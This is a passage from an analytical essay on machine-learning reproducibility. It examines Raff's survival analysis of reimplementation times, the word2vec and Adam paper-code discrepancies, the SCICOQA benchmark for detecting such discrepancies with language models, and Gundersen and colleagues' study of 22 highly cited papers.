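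Under this guess, the comparison for every success that took less than 218.8 days includes all 93 failures, and the comparison for every slower success includes none. The failures therefore contribute no information about time, and much of what the model learns is still just whether a paper was reproduced. After day 218.8, the only papers left are ones that Raff is known to have reproduced, so a Kaplan–Meier curve drawn from these data would fall to zero at his slowest dated success, as if every paper could be reproduced by then. It would have been more consistent to end the observation period for all papers on day 218.8 and count slower successes as not yet reproduced.

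### What went with faster reproduction

Raff fitted two versions of the model. In the linear version, which uses the formula above, four features were significant: readability, pseudo-code, theoretical or experimental emphasis, and algorithm difficulty. The other version replaces βx with a large set of decision trees, which can capture effects that level off or reverse. Raff compared the two by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of papers that a model puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The linear version scored 0.73 and the trees 0.80, but Raff chose the trees' settings from 100 trials by this same measure, which inflates their score.

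Several results differ from those of 2019. In the table, a ratio above 1 means faster reproduction.

| Feature | 2019: did Raff succeed? | 2021: how fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-code | none did as well as the fuller kinds; step-code did worse | none 1.97; step-code 0.52; fuller kinds about 1 |
| Emphasis | experimental papers did best, then balanced, then theoretical | balanced 1.57; experimental 0.86; theoretical 0.73 |
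| Hyperparameters | stating them went with success | not significant in the linear version (p = 0.49); important in the trees |
| Equations | fewer went with success | trees: up to five a page faster than none |
| Proofs | no association | trees: more were faster, up to one per two pages |
| Graphs | no association | trees: one or more a page slightly slower |
| Length | no association | trees: longer was faster, up to about 35 pages |
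| Year of publication | no association | trees: slower since 2005; linear ratio 1.00 |

The linear version gives some support to the results for pseudo-code and emphasis. Only the trees support the last four rows, and none of those features came close to significance in the linear version. Raff takes the slowdown since 2005 as support for the worry that machine learning is entering a reproducibility crisis, which the 2019 data hadn't shown. One curve from a flexible model fitted to 183 papers is weak evidence for that, especially when the linear estimate for the year is 1.00, give or take a few percent.

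Raff's recommendation to keep equations few in the main text and put proofs in an appendix is also weakly supported. In the linear version, papers with an appendix had a ratio of 0.57 (p = 0.07), meaning they took longer to reproduce.

Raff explains the change for graphs by saying that they don't affect whether a paper can be reproduced, only how long it takes if it can. The Cox model cannot separate these effects because it treats a failure as a success that hasn't happened yet. A feature that makes success less likely and one that delays it therefore both lower the hazard. Separating the effects requires a model in which some papers are never reproduced, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) call a mixture or "cure" model in *Survival Analysis Part IV*.

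Readability has the largest ratios: 4.46 for papers that Raff read once, 2.70 for two or three readings, 0.85 for four or five, and 0.27 for more. This grade is more circular here than in 2019, because a paper that someone works on for two years will get more readings however well it is written.

Raff interprets the hazard ratio of 4.46 as a 4.46-fold reduction in reproduction time, a common kind of mistake. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns that these ratios compare momentary rates and are often misinterpreted. A ratio of 4.46 means a time 4.46 times shorter only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard fell in inverse proportion to the square root of elapsed time, the same ratio would mean a time about twenty times shorter. The model does imply that if Raff had reproduced 30% of the baseline papers by a certain day, he would have reproduced 1 − 0.7^4.46,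 or about 80%, of otherwise identical papers with a ratio of 4.46 by then.

### Released code and speed

Papers whose authors released code had a ratio of 1.52 in the linear version, with a p-value of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly slower reproduction to nearly three times the rate. In the trees, available code was also associated with faster reproduction. Raff's summary of the code result is muddled, because he writes that it became non-significant in the 2019-style test on the smaller sample, although it had not been significant before.

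If the effect is real, reading the code cannot explain it, because Raff had not looked at the code of any of these papers before succeeding. He suspects that he tried harder when released code gave him confidence that the results could be obtained. That would be a benefit of releasing code that no rerun would detect. But his rule of dropping a paper once he had looked at its code could produce the same pattern, by removing slow attempts as well as failures from the group with code.

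### Why people give up

Survival methods assume that censoring is uninformative. For Joost, this means the paper he dropped on day 6 was as likely to work out later as the papers he kept. People usually give up on a paper because it is going badly, so the assumption is doubtful. Clark and colleagues suggest checking the best and worst cases. If the dropped paper would have worked on day 6, the share reproduced by day 9 is 80%. If it would never have worked, the share is 60%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 70% lies between them, and the data cannot determine the true share.

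Simple counting and the Kaplan–Meier method also measure different things. Giving up is a competing risk, an event that prevents the one of interest. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the Kaplan–Meier figure in such cases as the probability in an ideal world without the competing event. So Joost had reproduced 60% of the papers by day 9, and the Kaplan–Meier method estimates that he would have reproduced 70% if he had never given up. The second figure is closer to what independent reproducibility means, but it depends on an assumption about papers that nobody finished reproducing. Raff's check with the median doesn't test this assumption, because it only changes the date he is assumed to have stopped. A limit fixed in advance, such as the forty hours that Gundersen and colleagues allowed, avoids the problem because every unfinished attempt then stops for the same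 reason.

The times also all come from one person. In 2019 Raff wanted his survival model to include properties of the people implementing the papers, but he was the only one, so it includes only properties of the papers and the year of the attempt. The baseline hazard is therefore Raff's own, and a specialist in Bayesian methods would have a different one. The baseline also changes with software. A neural network that took weeks to program in 2012 might take an afternoon with PyTorch. Unlike the presence of pseudo-code, a reproduction time depends on the reproducer and the date as well as the paper, so "this paper takes 50 days" is incomplete.

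Statisticians have a tool for the differences between people. Clark and colleagues describe "frailty" models, which give each group of related cases, such as the members of a family, a shared factor for whatever nobody measured. For reproduction, the hazard would become

h(t | x, r) = h₀(t) z_r exp(βx)

where z_r is larger for a faster reproducer r. Estimating it requires many people, preferably with some papers in common. Even then, comparing papers remains difficult. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, caution that unmeasured differences complicate these ratios. The papers that are easy for unrecorded reasons drop out first, so the well-written and badly written papers still open after a year may differ in much more than their writing.

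A short reproduction time doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is right. Raff cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who could reproduce only 7 of 18 papers on neural recommendation systems with "reasonable effort" and found that better-tuned older methods could beat 6 of those 7. In his own data, Raff recorded only whether and when he matched the published results.

Raff and Farris later cited the analysis as an example of what reviewers should ask for: numbers drawn from imperfect data with a model that allows for the flaws. The model allows for censoring, but the censoring times were a guess, and only better records can fix that. Raff calculates that 125 people repeating his eight-year effort would spend a thousand years of work in total. He asks that anyone attempting reproductions at least write down the time spent, which takes little effort.

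## word2vec and Adam: what released code can hide

Raff's two analyses found no clear association between released code and successful reimplementation. In their 2022 essay, Raff and Farris argued that releasing code can make a field's research less reproducible in the long run. They were responding to the checkbox that nearly all machine-learning conferences had adopted for submissions that include code, and to reviewers who often treat a ticked box as a sign of reproducibility.

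### The argument

Raff and Farris accept that released code makes reruns easier and helps a working method spread. Their objection builds on the axiom that a successful rerun is not enough. If that is right, a code policy should be judged by whether it makes more papers independently reproducible, and extra reruns should count for little.

They then ask what happens when authors publish no code. Anyone who wants to use the method has to program it from the paper. If the paper is incomplete, the attempts fail, few people build on the method, and the authors have a reason to explain it properly. If the attempts succeed, several people have confirmed and understood the method. Published code removes this pressure, because people can use the method without understanding the paper.

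Raff and Farris also see a moral hazard in releasing code, because it shields authors from the consequences of a poor explanation. Explaining the method is the authors' job, but code brings them users and citations even when they do it badly, so they can leave the tedious details to the code. Reviewers can run the program and see that it works without noticing that it differs from what the paper describes. They could read the code, but Raff and Farris cite research suggesting that this takes more mental effort than reading good prose.

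Their two examples are famous papers by successful researchers, whom they thought criticism would hurt less than it would hurt beginners.

### What word2vec does

word2vec is a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. From a large body of text it learns a list of numbers, a vector, for every word, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors captures some relations between words. In Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the standard example is that king minus man plus woman gives a vector closest to that of queen.

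The program has two training methods. CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram uses the middle word to predict its neighbours. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair of a middle word I and a neighbour O, the program draws k random words and learns to tell the neighbour from the random ones. Training tries to raise

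log σ(v′_O · v_I) + Σ log σ(−v′_i · v_I)

where the sum runs over the k random words and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is in the middle and v′ for when it is a neighbour or a random word.

### Where the program and the papers part

Raff and Farris's evidence for a paper–code discrepancy is a blog post by Bhat (2019), *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong*. Bhat spent two months following the paper without reaching word2vec's scores, then read the C program and concluded that the paper's algorithm was a fabrication. According to the post, the program keeps two vectors per word, which the word2vec papers never mention. It starts the middle-word vectors at random values and the others at zero, and it updates the middle word's vector only after processing the neighbour and all the random words.

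Most of this accusation is wrong. The two vectors are in the equations of the second paper, where Mikolov and colleagues call them "input" and "output" representations, and *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) also gives every word two vectors in its description of skip-gram. The delayed change follows from the formula above, because v_I occurs in every term and an ordinary training step adds up the contributions of all the terms before changing v_I. Changing v_I after each word, as the popular explanations suggest, departs from the paper.

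That leaves the starting values, which neither paper gives in describing the models. Bhat guesses that starting from zeros protects the middle word from random words that training has hardly touched. The formula supports the guess, because the push a random word gives to v_I is proportional to that word's own vector, so a zero vector gives no push. But Bhat didn't test whether the starting values explained the missing points, so nobody knows why those two months of work failed.

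Other readers of the same program had found firmer discrepancies earlier. In February 2014, Goldberg and Levy listed some "peculiarities" of the code in *word2vec Explained*. One is that the program deletes rare words and some very frequent ones before it looks for neighbours, so it pairs some words that are further apart in the text than the window setting suggests. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) noted in a footnote to *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that the program also uses a different formula from the published one for thinning out frequent words. In *kōan*, İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) described an error in the program's CBOW training step.

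| Step | The 2013 papers | The released program | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | not given with the models | random for v, zero for v′ | Bhat, 2019 |
| Chance of dropping a word with frequency f (threshold t) | 1 − √(t/f) | 1 − t/f − √(t/f) | Levy and colleagues, 2015 |
| When to drop words | order not spelled out | before pairing words with neighbours | Goldberg and Levy, 2014 |
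| CBOW training step | surrounding vectors averaged | correction not divided by the number of vectors | İrsoy and colleagues, 2020 |

The differences in the second and third rows probably matter little. With the usual threshold of 0.00001, the paper's formula keeps a word that makes up one in 10,000 words of the text 32% of the time, while the program keeps it 42% of the time. For the most common words, the two formulas give nearly the same result. Levy and colleagues found that dropping frequent words before pairing and dropping them afterward had comparable effects on performance.

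The CBOW error is more serious. In the phrase "the dog laughed", CBOW averages the vectors of "the" and "laughed" to predict "dog". Each vector supplies half of the average, so each should get half of the correction, but the program gives each the whole correction. With ten surrounding words, the correction is ten times too large. Lowering the learning rate, which scales all corrections, can't fully repair this. The size of the error varies because the program picks the number of surrounding words at random, and the error affects only the surrounding words' vectors, not those of the word to be predicted.

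İrsoy and colleagues trained vectors on all of Wikipedia with their own corrected program and with Gensim, a popular library that contains the same error. Averaged over five tests of word similarity and analogy, CBOW scored 0.646 in Gensim and 0.707 in the corrected program, while skip-gram scored 0.693 and 0.694. The two CBOW scores are comparable because the team chose the best of four learning rates for each program on those same tests. They did not tune skip-gram this way, so CBOW's small lead over it may mean nothing. In a test of finding names in text, the correction raised CBOW from 84.4% to 87.8%, close to skip-gram's 88%. But on two sentence-level tests, Gensim's faulty CBOW scored higher.

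Until then most researchers had believed that CBOW was faster but skip-gram was better. Stratos, one of the team, had reported the same ranking in 2015. In the corrected program, skip-gram took 3.3 times as long to train as CBOW, so people who chose it for its quality may have accepted the longer training time because of a bug.

Raff and Farris don't mention this error, although it supports their argument better than Bhat's post does. Gensim is such a close translation of the C program that, as Bhat observes, even the variable names match. Anyone who compared the two programs would have found that they agreed and taken that as confirmation. People working out the training step from the paper might also have made mistakes, but probably not all the same one.

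### Six years of silence

Raff and Farris write that six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the paper and the code perform different steps, and that this made word2vec impossible for anyone to reproduce. The first claim is mistaken, because Goldberg and Levy published their list four months after the second paper. Raff and Farris even cite that note, as an example of research done through the released code.

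The second claim looks too strong. The skip-gram vectors from the new program of İrsoy and colleagues score almost the same as Gensim's, 0.694 against 0.693. More recently, the blog post *reproducing word2vec with jax* implemented CBOW afresh in a few dozen lines. Its vectors put "france" nearest to "paris" and complete "Berlin is to Germany as Tokyo is to" with "japan". Neither program is a strict reimplementation, because İrsoy and colleagues had studied the original code, and the blog post took its settings from that code and compared no scores. Still, the two programs make it hard to believe that word2vec cannot be rebuilt from its published description. The blog post's program also computes its training steps automatically from the averaged context vectors, so it cannot contain the CBOW error.

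The released program also misled users in a subtler way, because they credited its algorithm with gains that came largely from its settings. An earlier comparison by Baroni and colleagues had found word2vec clearly better than older methods that count how often words occur together. Levy and colleagues traced much of the advantage to choices built into word2vec, such as giving nearby words more weight and picking rare words more often when it samples random words. Mikolov and colleagues had mentioned some of these choices in passing and left others out of some of their papers. Baroni's team had used word2vec's recommended settings but had given the older methods no equivalent. When Levy and colleagues gave all the methods similar choices and tuned them alike, none was consistently best, though the older ones still lagged on one set of analogies. Levy and colleagues could separate the effect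 of the algorithm from that of its settings because they could read the program.

### Adam

The second example concerns training itself. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and an optimizer is the rule for changing them. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that became a default choice across the field. At step t it takes the gradient g_t of the error for a parameter θ and keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

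m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam corrects them and then updates the parameter:

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Adam's recommended values are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and v̂ equals g², so the parameter moves by almost exactly 0.001 whether the gradient is 5 or 0.005. Without the bias corrections, it would move about three times as far.

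Raff and Farris complain that neither the paper nor the code explains how Kingma and Ba arrived at the default values, which Kingma and Ba describe as good settings for the problems they tested. The reasons matter for ε, which prevents division by zero but can also change the size of Adam's steps. Kingma and Ba set it to zero when they analyse step size. For a parameter whose gradient stays at g, the step is α g/(|g| + ε). With ε at 10⁻⁸, the step's size is practically α unless the gradient is minute. If someone raises ε to 0.001, a parameter with a gradient of 0.001 moves only half as far, and one with a much smaller gradient hardly moves. Raff and Farris cite Yuan and Gao's finding that changing ε can greatly improve results. They add that many subfields began adjusting the defaults for their own kinds of network, which made later papers harder to reproduce.

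The Adam paper contains two epsilons. Kingma and Ba give a faster ordering of the calculation, which puts √v_t + ε̂ in the denominator and moves the bias corrections into the step size α. The two forms match when ε̂ = ε√(1 − β₂^t), but the paper doesn't state this conversion at that point. A programmer who uses 10⁻⁸ in the faster form is in effect using an ε about 32 times larger on the first step, though the difference fades over a few thousand steps. Two people can therefore follow the paper and write slightly different optimizers, and only their code will show which form each used.

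The correction by Loshchilov and Hutter (2019), the other one that Raff and Farris mention, concerns weight decay, the practice of pulling parameters towards zero to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The traditional way is to add a penalty to the error, which adds λθ to the gradient. In plain gradient descent this shrinks every parameter by the same fraction at each step. In Adam the extra term passes through the division by √v̂ with the rest of the gradient. Take two parameters that both equal 1, with λ = 0.01 and typical gradients of 10 and 0.1. The pull towards zero is about 0.001α for the first and 0.1α for the second, a hundredfold difference that nobody asked for. Loshchilov and Hutter take the decay out of the gradient and apply it separately:

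θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − d θ_(t−1)

Here d is the fraction by which every parameter shrinks. Kingma and Ba added "L2 weight decay" to the error function in one of their neural-network experiments, so their results may include the effect.

Adam is an odd example to use against released code. Raff and Farris concede that it is simple enough that many people have reproduced it, so it is sound by their own standard. Its weak points were questions the paper had not settled, which would have stayed open with or without code. Reimplementation didn't expose them either, because a programmer who correctly copies the published rule also copies its treatment of weight decay.

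### Would withholding code help?

Raff and Farris don't claim that papers without code are usually better. In a footnote, they admit that they lack comparable evidence for the benefits of withholding code and aren't sure how to design a good experiment. The closest thing to data in their argument is Raff's 2019 study, in which many of the papers he failed to reproduce came with code.

Raff's counts allow a rough test of whether a lack of code pushes authors to write complete papers. If it did, the papers without code should have been easier to reimplement, but Raff succeeded slightly less often with them, though the gap was not significant. The counts therefore don't support Raff and Farris's idea, although the pressure they describe might work only over many years, in a field where nobody can fall back on code.

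The idea also depends on authors responding when other people fail to reproduce their work, and only about half of those Raff wrote to did. When nobody can get a method to work, its authors may move on, and a good method described in a badly written paper disappears along with the bad methods.

Readers found every word2vec discrepancy in the table by reading the public program. Bhat got further in three days with the source code than in two months with the paper, and İrsoy and colleagues could link to the faulty line. Had Google kept the program private, fewer people would have inherited the CBOW error, but those who got better results than the published ones could not have found out why. The more persuasive part of Raff and Farris's essay is its argument about moral hazard. A tick-box policy does not reward authors for describing the starting values, and a working program makes the omission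 easy to overlook. That is a reason to ask for a complete paper as well as the code. Raff and Farris would not force authors to submit code. They want explicit guidelines for reviewers on judging reproducibility, and conference tracks for research on it.

### How common the gaps are

Two famous papers can't show how often code and paper disagree. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects such disagreements to test whether language models can find them. It counts a discrepancy only if it changes the method, the experiment or the mathematics, and sorts discrepancies into three types. In a "difference", the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a "paper omission", the code contains an important component that the paper leaves out. A "code omission" is the reverse.

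The test excludes bugs, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering such as adding a small number to a denominator for stability. These exclusions are reasonable for a test, but they would probably have ruled out word2vec's CBOW error, and Adam's ε is one of those small numbers.

Their real cases came from two sources. From GitHub, they gathered 10,636 user-reported issues in 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model narrowed these to 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. They also took 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a single paper with public code, many written for the ML Reproducibility Challenge. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these reports, and 65 passed the manual check. Two models then compared all the remaining candidates with the papers and code, and the researchers settled the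 disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers, 42 from GitHub and 50 from the reports.

In one example, a layer scales and shifts a network's internal signals. The paper lets the scale and shift take any value, but the code restricts both to the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can never amplify a signal or shift it downwards. Someone who programmed the layer from the paper would build a different network from the one in the code.

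Differences make up 55% of the real cases. Half of the discrepancies from the reproduction reports are paper omissions, compared with roughly a tenth of those from GitHub. Users seem to notice when the code contradicts the paper, but it takes someone attempting a reproduction to notice what the paper leaves out.

These figures don't show how often released code differs from its paper. Fifty discrepancies from 171 reports means that at most 29% of those papers had one that reached the dataset, but the reproducers may have missed others and did not choose their papers at random. The GitHub figure depends on who reports problems, and some of the repositories were not written by the papers' authors.

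For a smaller sample of 20 papers on language and vision, their own fields, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand every possible discrepancy that three models had reported beyond the known cases. Including the known cases but not minor ones, they counted 129 distinct discrepancies, or more than six per paper. A paper picked at random may well have fewer, because these 20 came from the dataset and each already had at least one recorded discrepancy. The count may also miss some, since it includes only those that somebody had reported or one of the three models had found.

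For the main test, the researchers gave 22 models the paper and its code in one prompt and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model judged whether the list contained the known discrepancy, and it agreed well with the researchers' own judgements on a sample. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini did best, each finding 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The researchers also had GPT-5 alter the code of 204 papers, half of them outside computer science, to create 543 artificial discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70% of these, but it may have had an advantage because it had made the changes. When given only the code, the leading models found about half as many of the real discrepancies.

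In the check of 20 papers, 95% of the discrepancies that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, as were 88% of GPT-5's, but each model found only about half of the discrepancies, which numbered at most 129. All the models tested have newer successors, and none could run the code, so current AI agents could probably do better. Even these results weaken Raff and Farris's claim that reading the code is too laborious to serve as a check, because a reviewer could now get a short, mostly accurate list of suspected discrepancies with very little effort, though only if the code has been released.

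Paper omissions, which are details in the code that the paper leaves out, were the hardest type of discrepancy for the models to find. A model can check each step in the paper against the code, but to find an omission it has to work out which of the code's many undescribed details matter. The starting values in word2vec are one such detail, as is anything an author leaves out of the paper because the code includes it.

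## Twenty-two highly cited papers, with and without shared code

Raff and Farris could argue about how released code affects reproduction but not measure it, because Raff never looked at a paper's code before his own version worked. Gundersen and colleagues used the original code wherever they could find it, and their results are the strongest evidence for sharing it. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), but only five of the fifteen that shared data alone (33%).

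The attempts seem to be several years older than the 2025 publication. *Performing reproductions to understand the state of reproducibility in current AI research* (Mølnå and Cappelen, 2018), a master's thesis that Gundersen supervised, reports 22 attempts on 30 highly cited papers. Both students are among the 2025 study's four authors. They could neither confirm nor reject one of their hypotheses in the thesis, that better-documented papers are easier to reproduce.

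### Sorting the papers

The team searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. For each year they took the ten with the most citations as of January 2018, skipping any that turned out not to be empirical. They dropped eight of the 30, including the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, because these required new data or special hardware. The overall success rate of 50% is for the remaining 22 papers. Counting the eight as not reproduced lowers it to 37%.

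To find code, the team checked each paper for a link, searched the web and looked at the main authors' home pages. A paper counted as having code if its authors had published the program for their method and the program covered at least one experiment. Seven papers qualified, making them type R4 in Gundersen's classification, and the other fifteen were type R3.

Two further rules kept papers out of the group with code. The team treated two papers with compiled programs, which people can run but not read, as if their authors had shared no code. They also classified a paper as data-only if they would have had to redo complicated or manual data preparation. This second rule puts some of the hardest papers into the data-only group whether or not they have code, so it could explain part of the gap. The team doesn't say how many papers it affected.

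The reproducers then worked on each paper for up to forty hours, one experiment at a time, usually starting with the first one the available materials allowed. For papers with code, they considered only the experiments the code covered and wrote new code for whatever was missing.

### What counted as success

The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so a paper that tests three methods on four datasets has twelve experiments. A reproduced experiment was "identical" if it gave the same outcome as the original, and "consistent" if the outcome differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion. Otherwise it failed. The verdict on a paper combined the verdicts on its experiments:

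- Success: every completed experiment was identical or consistent.
- Partial success: some completed experiments matched and others failed.
- Failure: every completed experiment failed.
- No result: the reproducers completed none.

| | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 (86%) |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 (33%) |

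A paper counted as a success if every experiment the reproducers completed matched, even if they left others unfinished. The five successful papers with code contain 55 experiments, of which the reproducers completed 19. For one of these papers, they completed only one of ten. By contrast, they completed all 46 experiments of one data-only paper, which counted as a partial success because 34 matched and 12 failed.

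Only two of the 22 papers, one from each group, pass Raff's rule that 75% of a paper's claims must hold, if each experiment counts as a claim and each unfinished one as unconfirmed. Counting experiments instead of papers puts the papers without code ahead. The reproducers matched about 20 of the 45 experiments they completed for papers with code (44%), and about 41 of 74 for papers without it (55%). But two papers dominate those totals, the one without code that had 34 matches and one with code for which all 24 completed experiments failed, so this reversal is weak evidence about the effect of sharing code. The 86% and 33% depend heavily on the rule for combining experiments.

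### How much 22 papers can show

With so few papers, the uncertainty is large. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 49% to 97% for six out of seven and 15% to 58% for five out of fifteen, so the two overlap slightly.

Fisher's exact test addresses the difference directly. Eleven of the 22 papers were at least partly reproducible. If shared code had nothing to do with it, the eleven successes would fall on the 22 papers at random, and the test asks how often at least six of them would land on the seven papers with code. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the answer is

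[C(7, 6) × C(15, 5) + C(7, 7) × C(15, 4)] / C(22, 11) = (21,021 + 1,365) / 705,432 ≈ 0.032

Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Small changes in the classification change this number a lot. If the two papers with compiled programs, neither of which the team could reproduce, had counted as papers with code, six of nine papers with code would have been at least partly reproducible, against five of thirteen without, and the p-value would have been about 0.39. The verdict on one paper about classifying satellite-type images also seems to have changed, from a failure in the table of the preprint by Gundersen and colleagues to a success in the published table. The published verdict fits the definition, since all six completed experiments matched. With the earlier verdict, ten papers would have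 been at least partly reproducible, which is also the number in the thesis, and the p-value would have been about 0.17.

The evidence looks stronger if only full successes count. Five of the seven papers with code were full successes, compared with one of the fifteen without, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. I would put less weight on that p-value than its size suggests because of how the rule treats unfinished experiments.

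### Running out of time

Twelve of the 22 attempts ran out of time, ten of them on data-only papers. The team also recorded forty hours when an experiment needed more hardware than they had or when they saw no chance of a result in the time left, so they sometimes spent less time than recorded.

The forty-hour limit affects the papers without code more. One matching experiment is enough for a partial success, so extra time can only turn failures into partial successes. Of the ten data-only papers that the team did not reproduce, seven had run out of time, three of them with no completed experiment and another three with just one. If more time had produced a single match for each of the seven, the rate for data-only papers would have been 80% instead of 33%. That is an upper limit, and some of the seven would surely have failed anyway. The 33% measures how many data-only papers a small team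 could partly reproduce in forty hours, and is weak evidence of how many could be reproduced eventually.

The only failure among the papers with code had a different cause. The reproducers stopped after ten hours because part of the code was missing, and they left three other papers with code unfinished for the same reason.

### Poorly described data

The team recorded 69 problems of 20 types. For each type, they calculated the share of affected papers that they failed to reproduce. They failed to reproduce half of all the papers, so a type of problem is informative only if its share is well above or below 50%. The table gives the main types, with counts calculated from the published shares.

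| Problem | Papers affected | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online differs from the one the paper specifies | 5 | 5 |
| The paper doesn't say how the data were split for training and testing | 4 | 4 |
| The authors shared only a compiled program | 2 | 2 |
| The authors didn't share the preprocessed data | 4 | 3 |
| The paper describes the experiment ambiguously | 7 | 5 |
| The paper describes the implementation ambiguously | 12 | 7 |
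| The authors didn't share parameters or hyperparameters | 6 | 2 |
| The authors shared code for the method but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| It is unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
| The code doesn't fix its random numbers | 4 | 0 |

Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting data is extremely important, while the quality of the code's documentation hardly matters as long as the code is public. The first conclusion is plausible, because nobody can match a result on the wrong dataset. If five papers were drawn at random from the 22, all five would be failures only 1.8% of the time. But with 20 types of problem, one or two such patterns could arise by chance. The effects of code and data are also hard to separate. A program that loads and splits the data contains the details that these papers left out, so some of the data problems may have prevented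 reproduction only because there was no code to consult.

The second conclusion has much weaker support. A reproducer can complain about undocumented or incomplete code only if there is code, so these problems presumably arose in the seven papers with code, and the team reproduced six of those. Papers with code problems were therefore reproduced more often simply because papers with code were. With only one failure among the seven, the team can't tell whether good documentation makes a difference. The same effect explains why the team's statistical model oddly treats failing to fix the random numbers as one of the strongest signs of a reproducible paper. The model had 20 features for 22 papers and no separate test data, so its 91% accuracy means little.

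The result for hyperparameters contradicts Raff, who had much more success reproducing papers that stated them. This is most likely because a reproducer with the code can often find the values there, while Raff worked only from the papers.

One of the successes suggests that incomplete materials can slow a reproduction even when they don't change the verdict. The reproducers needed 33 hours for a 2014 paper by Rodriguez and Laio on clustering, the sorting of data into groups, although its authors had shared code. Bibal, Minton and colleagues (2025), in *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science*, used the paper to test an AI tool that finds gaps in released materials. The missing pieces included the code for a figure about face photographs, data files in the right format and the hyperparameter values for each experiment. Acting as the authors, Bibal's team filled the gaps, partly with code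 from the earlier reproduction. Two people who didn't know the paper then redid the experiments in about an hour each. This is one paper with ideally cooperative authors, and the hour leaves out the work of filling the gaps. Still, the difference is large for reproducers working under a forty-hour limit.

### A rerun compared with a reimplementation

The 86% and the 33% are hard to interpret mainly because they measure different activities. The reproducers mostly ran the original programs for papers with code, but wrote their own for papers with data only. (One sentence in the study says that they implemented the papers with code from scratch, but this contradicts the rest of the description and is probably a mistake.) In the example of the invented paper, Marta's check was the first kind and Joost's was the second. Marta's 84% would have counted as an identical result, although the improvement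 came from averaging that the invented paper doesn't mention.

The gap therefore shows that rerunning is easier than reimplementing, at least within forty hours. It doesn't show that papers with code are more independently reproducible, because nobody tried to reimplement those seven papers without the code. Those papers may also have been easier to reproduce for other reasons. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code have more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, but caution that this is only a correlation. To separate the effect of the code from other differences between papers, researchers need to give several teams the same paper and choose at random which teams also get the code, as Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) did with a social science study in *The reliability of replications*.

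Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that "repeatability is not reproducibility" and that the code may not implement the method in the paper, citing Raff and Farris. They add that results from a rerun might not reflect a true finding unless the reproducers check and understand the code. Their own reproducers had to extend and debug some of the code, so they presumably understood it better than someone who only reran it, but the study doesn't report a systematic comparison of code and paper.

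They also cite three studies in which running the authors' code worked much less often. Arvan, Pina and Parde could repeat 25% of the papers they selected, Stodden, Seiler and Ma 26%, and Collberg and Proebsting 32%. The 86% is probably higher partly because the papers were famous, each received hours of work, and the bar for partial success was low.

The study is still good evidence that authors should share code. Reproducers usually matched at least one result when they had the code, but usually matched none without it. The team recommends that conferences expect code and data by default and suggests rejecting papers whose authors give poor reasons for withholding them.

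### The criticism of Raff's sample

The study's reproduction rate for data-only papers was 33%, about half of Raff's 63.5%, although both figures come from reimplementation. Gundersen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Raff's choice of papers, which leaned towards statistical methods. They argue that knowing one such method helps with reimplementing the next, whereas their own papers covered a wider range of topics and they had less experience with each.

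The argument about experience isn't very convincing, because Raff did not do significantly better in later years. What he had learned before 2012 could still have helped him, though. The team admits that choosing highly cited papers could also push the rate up, since many people have already found those papers useful.

They also complain that Raff doesn't explain how he interpreted claims or which data he used. The second omission matters less than it seems, because he recorded whether at least one of a paper's datasets was public. His rate for papers with a public dataset was 64.8%, which is the closest match to their data-only group. They call his 75% rule less restrictive than their "success". That is true when reproducers complete all of a paper's experiments, but they did this for only three papers.

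The time limit is a more obvious explanation. Raff had no time limit, and many of his successes might have been failures or "no result" under the forty-hour rule.

### From 22 papers to a whole field

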